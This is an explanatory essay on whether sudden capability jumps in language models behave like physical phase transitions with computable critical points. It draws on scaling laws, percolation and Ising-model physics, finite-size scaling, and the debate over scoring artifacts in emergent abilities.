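# What computable critical points would imply for predicting dangerous AI capability jumps

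## The argument from known critical points to forecastable jumps

A capability jump is a steep rise in an AI model's measured ability over a narrow range of scale or training. Language models have shown many such jumps. For example, a small model may do no better than chance on arithmetic questions, and neither may one ten times larger, but a somewhat larger model suddenly does well. Researchers often call these jumps phase transitions, the physics term for changes such as water boiling or a heated magnet losing its magnetism. In physics, a phase transition happens at a critical point, a definite value of temperature or some other quantity, and physicists can often calculate or measure that value before a system reaches it. If capability jumps were phase transitions in the same sense, developers and governments might learn in advance the scale at which a model would become able to do something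 dangerous, such as help a novice build a biological weapon.

That hope depends on several separate claims about physics, AI models and timing. Stating them requires some terms from language model training.

### How developers train and measure a language model

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. During training, software feeds the model a batch of text, compares its probabilities with the tokens that actually follow, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made those tokens more probable. Each round of these adjustments is a training step. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training.

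Training has two main stages. Pretraining produces a base model by training on an enormous and varied body of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, estimates that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training refines the base model with chosen examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people or automatic checkers rate well. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026) says that, roughly, pretraining gives the model knowledge and post-training lets the model access it.

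Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a training run uses. For a standard language model a simple approximation gives it:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations to train, according to a table in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* by Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022). Dividing that total by 6 × 175 billion gives roughly 295 billion training tokens. The largest training runs have since likely passed 10²⁶ operations, more than 300 times GPT-3's total. Bengio and colleagues report that the compute used to train the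 most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year.

Developers measure how well a base model has learned by its pretraining loss, also called cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity. Raschka explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next word. If that probability is 25%, its negative natural logarithm is 1.39; at 50% it is 0.69, and at 100% it is zero. The loss is the average of this value over every token in a text that the model did not see in training, so it is lower when the model assigns higher probabilities to the tokens that actually appear.

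Small differences in loss matter. In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to these losses, which fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A drop of 0.156 means that the probability the model gives the correct next token rises by about 17%, as a geometric average over the text. But loss covers only the first stage of training and does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, as Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

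Loss falls with compute in a regular way, and a scaling law is a fitted formula for that regularity. A common form is:

L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α)

In the formula L = L∞ + A·C^(−α), L is the predicted loss and C is the number of operations used in training. L∞ is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because no reader can guess every next word of a text. Researchers fit the constants A and α to a series of training runs. With illustrative values of L∞ = 1.5, A = 8 and α = 0.05, the predicted loss for a run of 10²⁴ operations is 1.5 + 8 × (10²⁴)^(−0.05), or about 2.005. Ten times the compute lowers it to about 1.950, and a hundred times lowers it to about 1.901. Each tenfold increase removes about 11% of the loss above L∞, so halving that part would take about a million times the compute.

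Developers can fit the formula on cheap runs and use it to predict the loss of an expensive run before paying for it. Wei and colleagues note that such curves have held across more than seven orders of magnitude. The curves are also smooth, so no value of C stands out on them as the start of something new.

### Smooth loss and sudden abilities

Abilities on particular tasks do not always follow the smooth curve. In 2022 Wei and colleagues collected dozens of such cases and defined an emergent ability as one that "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". As scale increases, performance on these tasks stays close to random guessing until some threshold, then rises well above chance.

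One example is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. The scores of GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations (13 billion parameters). The scores of Google's LaMDA models made the same jump at about 10²³ operations (68 billion parameters).

The Word in Context test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, is another case where a forecast went badly wrong. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one worked example, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. They proposed training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. DeepMind's Chinchilla also did no better than chance. But more scale was enough for Google's PaLM, which scored above chance with the same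 general design as GPT-3, 540 billion parameters and about 2.5 × 10²⁴ training operations.

A model can gain abilities suddenly while its loss curve stays smooth, because the loss is an average over a huge variety of text and can hide abrupt changes in individual skills. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describe one proposed explanation, the quantisation model of scaling. In this account, a model learns many small units of skill, each perhaps abruptly. It learns them at different times because the text calls for some far more often than others, so the many small drops in loss add up to a smooth curve. Abilities also don't depend on size alone. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) cites evidence that models of the same size can either solve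 a task reliably or fail it entirely, depending on the random numbers their training started from.

Wei and colleagues write that the qualitative change at the threshold is also known as a phase transition. Citing a 1987 paper by Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg, they explain the term as a dramatic change that "would not have been foreseen by examining smaller-scale systems", which makes unpredictability part of its meaning. Physicists use a stricter definition that does not require unpredictability. They define a phase transition as a change of behaviour that becomes a true mathematical singularity, such as a break in a curve, as the system grows without limit. It occurs at a definite value of a control parameter, the quantity that an experimenter varies. For some idealised magnets, theorists can work out the critical temperature with pen and paper.

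So calling a jump a phase transition in the 2022 usage means that smaller models gave no sign of it, whereas in the physicists' usage it suggests that someone might have computed where it would happen. Others intend neither meaning. Barez and colleagues, for example, apply the term broadly to qualitative shifts in a model's behaviour or internal structure, whether or not they are discontinuous. Researchers also dispute whether some reported jumps are real or result from how the tests are scored. A forecaster who wants help from physics needs the physicists' strict sense, which the argument below uses throughout.

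### Why safety researchers worry about unforeseen jumps

The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* says that "new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably" and counts this among the technical obstacles to managing AI risk. Its example is again arithmetic. Models improved sharply at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step, though one might have expected gradual improvement as models grew. Arithmetic is harmless, but Bengio and colleagues are concerned with abilities of strategic importance, whose sudden arrival would be hard to plan for. They add that developers cannot always predict what behaviours a new model will have, and that researchers disagree about how unpredictable the jumps are.

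Developers who discover a dangerous ability only after building a model have few options. In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because pre-release tests of the finished models could not rule out that they would help novices develop biological weapons. Governments have the same problem on a longer timescale. Rules made too early may be ineffective or harmful, but waiting for firm evidence may leave society exposed, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma." A trustworthy forecast would ease this dilemma by providing evidence about an ability before the ability existed.

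Barez and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that if an ability can appear after a small increase in training, a clean test result at an intermediate checkpoint offers limited assurance about the finished model. Trends in smaller models are likewise a poor guide to larger ones if an ability can appear after a small increase in size. Scaling laws make the overall loss predictable before training begins, they write, but phase transitions break this kind of extrapolation for individual capabilities. Researchers have found internal changes that come before a jump in behaviour and might serve as warnings, but nearly all of these findings are retrospective, made by studying the completed mechanism in a trained model and then looking for its traces in the saved checkpoints.

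The question became more practical that same month, when OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use loss to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. As Kaplan describes the proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would commit not to cross each limit until they reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Anyone setting such a limit would want to know which capabilities models might gain beyond it. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky said in response to OpenAI's graph that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which values of the loss (quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

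### The argument in five premises

Known critical points would provide exactly that missing information. The case for expecting them to do so runs as follows:

1. Researchers can locate the critical point of a strict phase transition before the system reaches it.
2. Capability jumps in AI models are strict phase transitions.
3. Researchers can locate the critical points of these jumps for real models, either by theory or by extrapolation from models that do not yet show the ability.
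4. Each critical point stays at a fixed value of a variable that people can track.
5. The distance left on that variable gives enough time to act.

If all five hold, developers and governments can forecast dangerous capability jumps early enough to prepare for them.

Premise 1 concerns only physics and could be checked without training any models. Premise 2 applies the lesson from physics to AI. It requires a singularity that appears in the limit of ever larger systems, so anyone defending it must say what is growing. A steep line on a graph is not enough, because it can still be smooth when examined closely.

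Even with both in place, a forecaster would know only that critical points exist and that people have found some in other systems. Premise 3 goes from there to a numerical forecast for a particular model and ability. Someone could accept premise 3 while rejecting premise 2, because small models might carry enough statistical information to reveal where a jump will come, whatever kind of change it is. Confidence in the forecast would then depend on its record with language models, and the comparison with physics would not support it.

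A forecaster must also state the critical point in terms of an index variable, which could be compute, training data, training steps or loss. Suppose a calculation predicts that a dangerous ability will appear at 10²⁷ operations, but a better training method later produces it with 10²⁶. A regulator watching for runs of 10²⁷ operations would notice too late. Premise 4 excludes such cases.

Premise 5 turns a distance on the index variable into warning time, the calendar time between a usable forecast and the jump. If the critical point lay at ten times the compute of today's largest run, and compute kept growing fivefold a year, the largest run would reach it in about 17 months. Whether that is enough depends on what people have to do before then. A company might design and test a new safeguard in that time, but major legislation, as Bengio and colleagues observe, typically takes years to draft,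 negotiate and implement.

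## How physicists find critical points in advance

Physicists can find a critical point in advance by calculating it from a model's equations, estimating it by simulating the model, or measuring it in one sample and applying the result to the next. All three methods require a clear definition of what drives the transition and what changes when it happens.

### Control parameters, order parameters and infinite systems

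In iron, temperature is the control parameter, the quantity that drives the transition. The order parameter, the quantity whose change marks the new phase, is the magnetisation, which measures how closely the atoms' small magnetic moments line up. Cold iron can stay magnetised without an outside magnet. As the iron heats up, its magnetisation falls, reaching zero at about 770 °C.

Iron's transition is continuous because the order parameter reaches zero without a jump, whereas in a first-order transition it jumps. For example, when water boils at ordinary atmospheric pressure, its density drops by a factor of about 1,600. Boiling also absorbs energy, called latent heat, while the water stays at 100 °C. Turning a litre of boiling water into steam takes more than five times as much energy as heating it from 0 °C to 100 °C.

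Many physicists reserve the term "critical point" for continuous transitions. Water's critical point in this sense is at about 374 °C and 218 times atmospheric pressure, where the difference between liquid and vapour disappears. The argument from critical points to forecasts requires only the wider sense, which also includes water's boiling point of 100 °C at atmospheric pressure.

Percolation theory, which studies how random connections join up, shows why the strict definition of a phase transition refers to an infinitely large system. Its classic application is liquid seeping through porous rock, but the simplest version uses a square grid. A computer fills each site with probability p, independently of the others, and two filled sites belong to the same cluster if they are horizontally or vertically adjacent. The control parameter is p, and the order parameter is the share of sites in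 the largest cluster. On an infinite grid, every cluster is finite when p is below about 0.5927, while above that value one infinite cluster contains a nonzero share of all the sites.

On a grid of only two by two sites, a path runs from top to bottom if at least one of the two columns is completely filled. Each column is full with probability p², so the probability of a path is:

R(p) = 1 − (1 − p²)² = 2p² − p⁴

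This curve rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and has no special point at 0.5927. Larger grids give longer polynomials, which Akhunzhanov, Eserkepov and Tarasevich (2022), in *Exact percolation probabilities for a square lattice*, calculated for grids of up to 17 × 17 sites. But a polynomial never has a break or a jump, however long it is. The percolation transition is therefore precisely defined only in an infinite system, as *Dimer Covering and Percolation Frustration* (2015) notes.

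The curve becomes steeper as the grid grows. Shchur showed this in *Incipient Spanning Clusters in Square and Cubic Percolation* for grids between 10 and 200 sites wide. Ziff and Newman measured a similar effect in *Convergence of threshold estimates for two-dimensional percolation*. They filled grids one site at a time and recorded the share of sites filled when a path first crossed the grid. The standard deviation of that share was about 0.063 on grids 16 sites wide and 0.008 on grids 256 sites wide. As the grid's width approaches infinity, the standard deviation goes to zero and the curve becomes a step.

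*Computing quantum phase transitions* (2007) describes the general rule that a finite size rounds and shifts the singularity. A litre of water contains about 3 × 10²⁵ molecules, so the rounding is usually far too small to notice. On a grid of a few hundred sites, the rounding is easy to see, and physicists can use it to work out where the infinite system's transition lies.

### Calculation, simulation and measurement

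The best-known exact calculation is for the Ising model, a simplified magnet. Each site of a square grid holds a spin that points up or down. Two neighbouring spins have energy −J if they point the same way and +J if they point in opposite directions, so spins tend to align at low temperatures and become disordered at high ones.

Hendrik Kramers and Gregory Wannier found the model's critical temperature in 1941, before anyone had solved the whole model. They wrote K for J/kT, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. They then showed that the model at one value of K corresponds exactly to the same model at another value, K*, with:

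sinh(2K) × sinh(2K*) = 1

The function sinh(x) is (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/2. Under this relation each high temperature has a low-temperature partner, and a singularity at one of them requires a singularity at the other. If the model has only one critical point, that point must therefore be its own partner, with K = K*. Then sinh(2K) = 1, which means that 2K = ln(1 + √2), and the critical temperature is:

T_c = 2J / (k ln(1 + √2)) ≈ 2.269 J/k

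Lars Onsager's full solution of 1944 confirmed the value without assuming that there was only one critical point.

A later formula, which Chen-Ning Yang published in 1952, gives the magnetisation at every temperature below the critical one:

M = [1 − sinh(2J/kT)^(−4)]^(1/8)

With temperature in units of J/k, the magnetisation is 1 at absolute zero, 0.91 at a temperature of 2.0, 0.78 at 2.2 and 0.61 at 2.26. It reaches zero at 2.269. More than half the loss happens in the last 0.4% of the temperature range, so even a continuous transition can look like a sudden collapse to someone who takes widely spaced readings.

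Few models have exact solutions. Ziff and Newman noted that no exact threshold was known for site percolation on the square grid, so physicists estimated it by simulation. Ziff and Newman's program fills an empty grid one site at a time in random order, merges clusters as they touch, and stops when a path crosses the grid. They repeated this 4 billion to 100 billion times for each grid size, which gave the probability of a crossing at every value of p.

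*Exact Percolation Probability on the Square Lattice* (Mertens, 2021) lists published estimates of the threshold, which became steadily more precise. In 1964 the estimate was 0.590, with an uncertainty of 0.010. Simulations of grids 250 sites wide gave 0.591 in 1967, and grids 2,048 sites wide gave 0.592745 in 1986. By 2008, simulations had reduced the uncertainty to 4 parts in 100 million.

Simulation can locate a transition that mathematicians do not yet fully understand. Physicists have long known that the site percolation threshold for a three-dimensional cubic grid is about 0.3116. But mathematicians had no proof until 2026 that the percolation transition is continuous in dimensions 3 to 10, according to *Reseña de «AI solves a ‘holy grail’ problem from probability theory»* (Alonso, 2026).

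For water, the simplest method is to heat some and read a thermometer. The result holds for the next kettle because one sample of pure water behaves like another, but it also depends on the pressure. At half of normal atmospheric pressure, water boils at about 81 °C. Physicists can predict this shift from measurements at sea level by using the Clausius–Clapeyron relation, which in its simplest form is:

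ln(P₂/P₁) = −(H/R) × (1/T₂ − 1/T₁)

T₁ and T₂ are the boiling points, in kelvins, at pressures P₁ and P₂. H is the latent heat, about 40,700 joules per mole, and R is the gas constant, 8.314 joules per mole per kelvin. If the boiling point is 373.15 K (100 °C) at P₁, the equation gives 354.4 K (about 81 °C) at half that pressure. One measured boiling point and one measured latent heat are enough to estimate boiling points across a range of pressures.

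This method requires someone to have already boiled water. For a new substance that has never been boiled, a physicist would have to calculate the boiling point from what is known about its molecules or extrapolate from smaller systems.

### Extrapolating from small grids

Finite-size scaling is a method for finding the critical point of an infinite system from the behaviour of small ones. It relies on the correlation length, which in percolation is roughly the typical width of the largest finite clusters. As p approaches the threshold p_c, the correlation length ξ grows without limit:

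ξ ∝ |p − p_c|^(−ν)

The exponent ν (the Greek letter nu) is 4/3 for percolation in two dimensions. On a grid L sites wide, clusters cannot grow wider than L. Once ξ is about as large as L, the grid looks as if it were already at the threshold. Setting ξ equal to L and solving for the distance from the threshold gives |p − p_c| ∝ L^(−1/ν), so a grid of width L has an apparent threshold of:

p_c(L) = p_c + a·L^(−1/ν)

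Here p_c is the threshold of the infinite grid, and a is a constant that depends on the type of grid and on how the physicist defines the apparent threshold. Since 1/ν is 3/4, doubling the width multiplies the error by 2^(−3/4), or about 0.595.

One definition of the apparent threshold is the value of p at which the probability of a crossing path equals p. This definition treats the whole grid as a single large site that counts as filled if a path crosses it. At the critical point, the pattern should look the same at both scales, so large sites should be filled as often as small ones. For the two-by-two grid, the condition is 2p² − p⁴ = p. Its solution between 0 and 1 is 0.618, so a calculation with only four sites comes within about 4% of the true threshold.

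Ziff and Newman's simulations gave apparent thresholds of 0.6069 for a width of 16 and 0.6016 for a width of 32. The extrapolation takes three steps:

1. The two values differ by 0.0053.
2. The error at width 32 should be 0.595 times the error at width 16, so this difference should be 0.405 times the error at width 16. That makes the error at width 16 about 0.0130.
3. Subtracting 0.0130 from 0.6069 gives an estimated threshold of 0.5939.

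Neither grid on its own came closer than 0.0089 to the true value of 0.5927, but the two together miss it by only 0.0012. Repeating the calculation with wider grids from the same simulations brings the estimate closer still:

| Widths used | Apparent threshold of the wider grid | Extrapolated threshold | Error of the extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 16 | 0.6069 | 0.5968 | 0.0041 |
| 16 and 32 | 0.6016 | 0.5939 | 0.0012 |
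| 32 and 64 | 0.5981 | 0.5930 | 0.0003 |
| 64 and 128 | 0.5960 | 0.5928 | 0.00006 |

To match the last row without extrapolating, a physicist using this definition would need a grid about 25,000 sites wide.

The calculation worked so well partly because theory had already supplied the exponent. Someone who didn't know the exponent could estimate it by using three grids instead of two. Grids of widths 16, 32 and 64 give a best-fitting exponent of about 0.60, rather than the correct 0.75, and an extrapolated threshold of 0.5914. That threshold's error is nearly five times the 0.0003 error from widths 32 and 64 with the correct exponent.

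The correct exponent also depends on what the physicist measures. On a square-shaped grid, the value of p at which a path crosses exactly half the time converges much faster, with an error proportional to L^(−7/4). At a width of 128, this value is within 0.0001 of the threshold. Ziff and Newman point out that an earlier team used the exponent 3/4 for a quantity that converges faster, and so estimated the threshold at 0.5931. With the right exponent, the same data give about 0.5927.

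More refined versions of the method are very precise. Mertens calculated exact crossing probabilities for grids of up to 24 × 24 sites and extrapolated to 0.592746050786. *Critical points of Potts and O(N) models from eigenvalue identities* (2015), by the physicist Jesper Jacobsen, used infinitely long strips instead. A strip four sites wide gives 0.5914, and extrapolating from strips of up to 21 sites gives 0.59274605079210. The two results first differ in the eleventh decimal place. But the gap is twice the uncertainty Mertens estimated, so his extrapolation was slightly less reliable than it appeared.

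Extrapolation fails if larger systems follow a different pattern from smaller ones. *Size-Driven Quantum Phase Transitions* (Bausch and colleagues, 2015) constructs quantum models in which this happens. The particles sit on a square grid and interact only locally, by the same rule everywhere. On every grid below a certain size, each particle has a definite state of its own when the system is at its lowest energy. Above that size, the lowest-energy states have a completely different, collective order. Extrapolating from any number of the smaller grids would give, in the paper's words, "completely misleading results".

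Bausch and colleagues designed their models to behave this way, so such failures may be uncommon. Still, the models show that a regular trend in small systems is not enough to justify an extrapolation. A physicist also needs a reason to think the trend continues, such as a theory that applies at every size or earlier successful extrapolations in similar systems.

### Universal exponents and particular critical points

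Very different systems can share the same critical exponents, the powers that describe how quantities change near a continuous transition. This property, called universality, lets physicists take the exponent ν from one system and use it in another. Close to the critical point, the correlation length is much larger than the distance between neighbouring sites, so the exponents depend on broad features such as the number of dimensions and the symmetry of the order parameter, rather than on the small-scale arrangement of the sites.

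The critical point itself does depend on the small-scale arrangement. The table compares three two-dimensional grids:

| Grid | Neighbours of each site | Critical temperature of the Ising model (J/k) | Site percolation threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeycomb | 3 | 1.519 | 0.697 |
| Square | 4 | 2.269 | 0.593 |
| Triangular | 6 | 3.641 | 0.500 |

On all three grids, the Ising magnetisation vanishes with exponent 1/8 and the percolation correlation length grows with exponent 4/3. But the Ising critical temperature more than doubles from the honeycomb to the triangular grid. Extra neighbours help keep the spins aligned, so it takes a higher temperature to disorder them. In percolation, extra neighbours provide more possible routes, so a path can form with fewer filled sites.

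Changing the rule also changes the threshold, even if the grid stays the same. In bond percolation, every site is present and the links between neighbouring sites are open or closed at random. Its threshold on the square grid is exactly 1/2, compared with 0.5927 for site percolation. Shchur notes that the probability of a crossing at the threshold, unlike the threshold itself, does not depend on the type of percolation. It depends only on the proportions of the sample, and for a square sample it is 1/2.

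A physicist who knows which universal family a new material belongs to can therefore predict the shape of its curve near the critical point, but still has to find the critical temperature. A related material's critical temperature could be a very poor estimate.

In percolation, at least, the threshold depends mostly on local structure. Oded Schramm conjectured that a close-up view is enough to estimate the threshold for many important mathematical structures, and Quanta Magazine (2023) reported that Philip Easo and Tom Hutchcroft had proved it. Two vast networks can differ in overall shape and still have nearly the same threshold if they look alike within a large enough neighbourhood of each site. So a physicist must know the small-scale structure accurately, but may not need to map the whole network.

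### Why a system can overshoot

At a first-order transition, the critical point is where two phases are equally stable. A system can go past that point and stay in its old phase, because the new phase must first form in some small region. Physicists call this state metastable. Experimenters have heated small drops of water, suspended in another liquid, to about 280 °C at atmospheric pressure without boiling them. When cooled, tiny drops of very pure water can stay liquid down to about −40 °C.

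The delay comes from the cost of making a boundary between the two phases. Suppose a bubble of steam with radius r forms in water that is hotter than its boiling point. The simplest theory gives its energy as:

E(r) = 4πr²γ − (4/3)πr³g

The first term is the cost of the bubble's surface, where γ is the energy per unit area. The second is the energy that the water gains by becoming steam, where g is the gain per unit volume. For a small bubble the surface term is larger, so the bubble tends to collapse. Beyond a radius of 2γ/g, the bubble lowers its energy by growing. To reach that size it has to get over an energy barrier of:

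E* = 16πγ³ / (3g²)

At the boiling point, g is zero and the barrier is infinitely high, so boiling can start this way only when the water is hotter than its boiling point. Random molecular motion can then carry a bubble over the barrier, but the average wait grows exponentially with E*/kT. For example, if the barrier is 80 times kT, doubling g reduces it to 20 times kT, which shortens the wait by a factor of e⁶⁰, or about 10²⁶, other things being equal. The water may therefore show no change over a wide range of temperatures and then boil almost at once.

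Scratches and trapped air in a kettle give bubbles a place to start, which is why water there boils close to 100 °C. In a smooth, clean cup in a microwave, water can heat well past 100 °C and then erupt when someone drops in a spoon. The boiling point is the same in both cases, but the temperature at which the water starts to boil depends on impurities, disturbances and how fast it heats. Some metastable states last practically forever. Diamond is less stable than graphite at room temperature and pressure, yet it does not turn into graphite on any human timescale.

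For a first-order transition, the calculated value shows when a change becomes favourable, but a barrier can delay the change itself until much later. Continuous transitions do not have this barrier. Systems near them tend to recover more and more slowly from small disturbances. Physicists call this critical slowing down and can sometimes use it as a warning sign.

### Transitions that no algorithm can find

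A complete description of a system is not always enough to work out its critical points. *Uncomputability of Phase Diagrams* (Bausch, Cubitt and Watson, 2019) proved that no general method exists for computing a phase diagram, which maps the phase a system is in at each value of its control parameters. The paper describes a family of quantum materials on a two-dimensional grid, in which neighbouring particles interact by the same rule everywhere and a single number, φ (phi), adjusts the interactions smoothly. No algorithm can draw the phase diagram for φ.

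The proof builds a computer into the material, with the digits of φ as the input. The lowest-energy state of the particles encodes a record of the computation. The proof arranges the interactions so that the material is in one phase if the computation eventually stops and in another if it runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether a computation will stop. An algorithm that could always identify the material's phase would decide this, so no such algorithm can exist.

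Simulating larger grids does not solve the problem. Just as a computation that has run for a billion steps may stop on the next one, the material's true phase may appear only on a grid larger than any physicists have studied. No algorithm can always determine how large a grid is large enough, because physicists could then simulate a grid of that size and read off the phase, which the proof rules out.

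The result rules out a version of premise 1 that covers every well-defined system. It does not make ordinary phase diagrams uncomputable. The materials in the proof are highly artificial, and physicists have calculated or measured the transitions of many real substances and simple models.

### What premise 1 can claim

Premise 1 is true if it means that researchers can often locate a strict phase transition before a particular system reaches it. To do this, they need an accurate model, measurements of the same kind of system, or a series of smaller systems with a well-understood trend. The predicted value applies to one system under stated conditions, and at a first-order transition the system may pass that value well before it changes.

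The closest counterpart to finite-size scaling in AI is forecasting a large model's abilities from those of smaller models. These forecasts would need similar support, including a rule that holds across model sizes and evidence that the smaller models are large enough to follow it.

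## Whether capability jumps are phase transitions in the strict sense

According to premise 2, capability jumps in AI models are strict phase transitions. The physical definition gives a checklist of four things to look for:

1. A named order parameter, such as the share of sites in the largest cluster in percolation.
2. A single named control parameter, such as the probability of filling each site, that varies while other conditions stay fixed.
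3. Sharpening towards a definite value of the control parameter as the system grows. Checking this requires a measure of the system's size, such as the width of the grid.
4. A structural change beneath the score. Something in the system must reorganise, as when separate clusters join into one, so that the jump does not come from the method of measurement alone.

### Steep curves and singularities

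Suppose the score on some task rises with a control parameter x along an S-shaped curve:

score(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(x − x_c)/w))

Here x_c is the point where the score passes 50%, and w sets the width of the rise. The score climbs from 10% to 90% over a range of about 4.4w. If w is 0.01, the graph may look like a step, but it is smooth at every point, including x_c.

Telling a steep curve from a singularity requires comparing systems of different sizes, because a single curve can be very steep in either case. If w stays at 0.01 however large the system becomes, the rise is a smooth crossover. If w shrinks in proportion to s^(−1/ν), where s is the size, the curve approaches a true step at x_c. With ν = 2, for example, a system 100 times larger has a rise one-tenth as wide. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a mathematical treatment of deep learning, therefore treats the width of the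 transition as the quantity to estimate.

Graphs of emergent abilities usually put model size or training compute on the horizontal axis, which makes scale the control parameter. Some other quantity must then grow for the curve to sharpen, and the graphs rarely show what that quantity would be.

### Multi-digit addition as a test case

Addition is one of the most cited examples of a capability jump. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives scores for three-digit addition at three model sizes. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

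For an addition task, the obvious choices are the score as the order parameter and scale as the control parameter. The number of digits could serve as the system's size, since a longer sum is a larger version of the same task.

Scale is a less precise control parameter than temperature. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) points out that temperature is a single quantity, whereas "scale" refers to a vast number of interdependent parameters, a vast body of interdependent text, or both. A developer could avoid this problem by fixing a training recipe, including the model's design, the mixture of text and the ratio of tokens to parameters, so that only compute varies. Any critical point would then apply only to that recipe, much as a percolation threshold applies only to one type of grid.

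The score has a more serious problem, because the way researchers calculate it can produce a jump by itself.

### How all-or-nothing scoring makes smooth progress look sudden

Tests of addition usually count an answer as correct only if every digit is right. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that this rule explains many reported jumps. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that it gets all k tokens right is:

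score = p^k

The table shows the result for an answer of ten tokens.

| Accuracy per token (p) | Score on the whole answer (p¹⁰) | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

When p rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the score jumps from about 11% to 60%, although the average number of wrong tokens falls only from 2 to 0.5. Small tests exaggerate the effect. On a test of 100 questions, a model that gets half its tokens right would score zero about nine times out of ten and would seem to have no ability.

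Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on OpenAI's GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. With all-or-nothing scoring, performance rose sharply for answers of four or five digits. The rise was gradual when they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to correct the answer. Using more test questions, they also found that even the smallest models did better than chance.

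Multiple-choice grading, like long answers, can produce such jumps. It gives full marks if the model's most probable option is correct and nothing otherwise, so on a question with two options, raising the correct option's probability from 0.49 to 0.51 turns failure into success. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks, Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the emergent abilities that the researcher Jason Wei had listed by hand appeared under either multiple-choice grading or exact matching. The multiple-choice jumps they examined in Google's LaMDA models disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the correct answer.

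They also created jumps deliberately. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct images, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted an image as reconstructed only if its error was below a chosen cutoff, the same networks appeared to gain the ability suddenly.

The p^k formula does not meet the checklist's third requirement. In their illustration, the loss per token falls as a power of the number of parameters, N. With an exponent of 1 for simplicity, p = e^(−c/N), where c is a constant, and the score is:

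score = e^(−kc/N)

Going from a score of 10% to 90% then takes about 22 times as many parameters, whether the answer has 5 tokens or 50. The longer answer needs ten times as many parameters to reach any given score, so on the usual logarithmic axis the whole curve shifts to the right without narrowing. As k grows, the midpoint increases without limit instead of approaching a fixed value, so this kind of jump is a smooth crossover.

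Real errors are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect in GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and other leading models of that year on three tasks: shifting each letter of a string, adding integers and multiplying strings of quantum operators. On all 19 combinations of model and task, the score fell faster with length than p^k. It stayed nearly perfect for short answers and then collapsed around a characteristic length, which ranged from 7 to 344 steps. A forecaster who measured p on short sums and raised it to the power k would therefore overestimate these models' scores on long sums. But the collapse is not evidence of a singularity, because several smooth curves fit it about equally well.

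### Objections to the scoring explanation

Some jumps still appear when the metric is changed. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a reply to the sceptics, Wei cites the task of converting words into the International Phonetic Alphabet, where the loss on the correct answer has a large kink as models grow. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that performance on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval, jumped once pretraining loss fell below a certain level, whether measured by the Brier score or by the probability of the correct choice. Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that "some previously claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages", and do not deny that real jumps may exist.

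According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang analyzed thousands of open models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transition on any of them. But pooling models with different designs and training data could blur jumps that occur at a different scale in each model family. If a jump still appears under a continuous metric, it must have some cause besides scoring, though it may still be a steep, smooth curve.

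Chance also affects whether a model gains a capability. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models at each size, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training data. The models were trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes they split into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. The split remained under a continuous measure, the highest loss on any single token of the answer.

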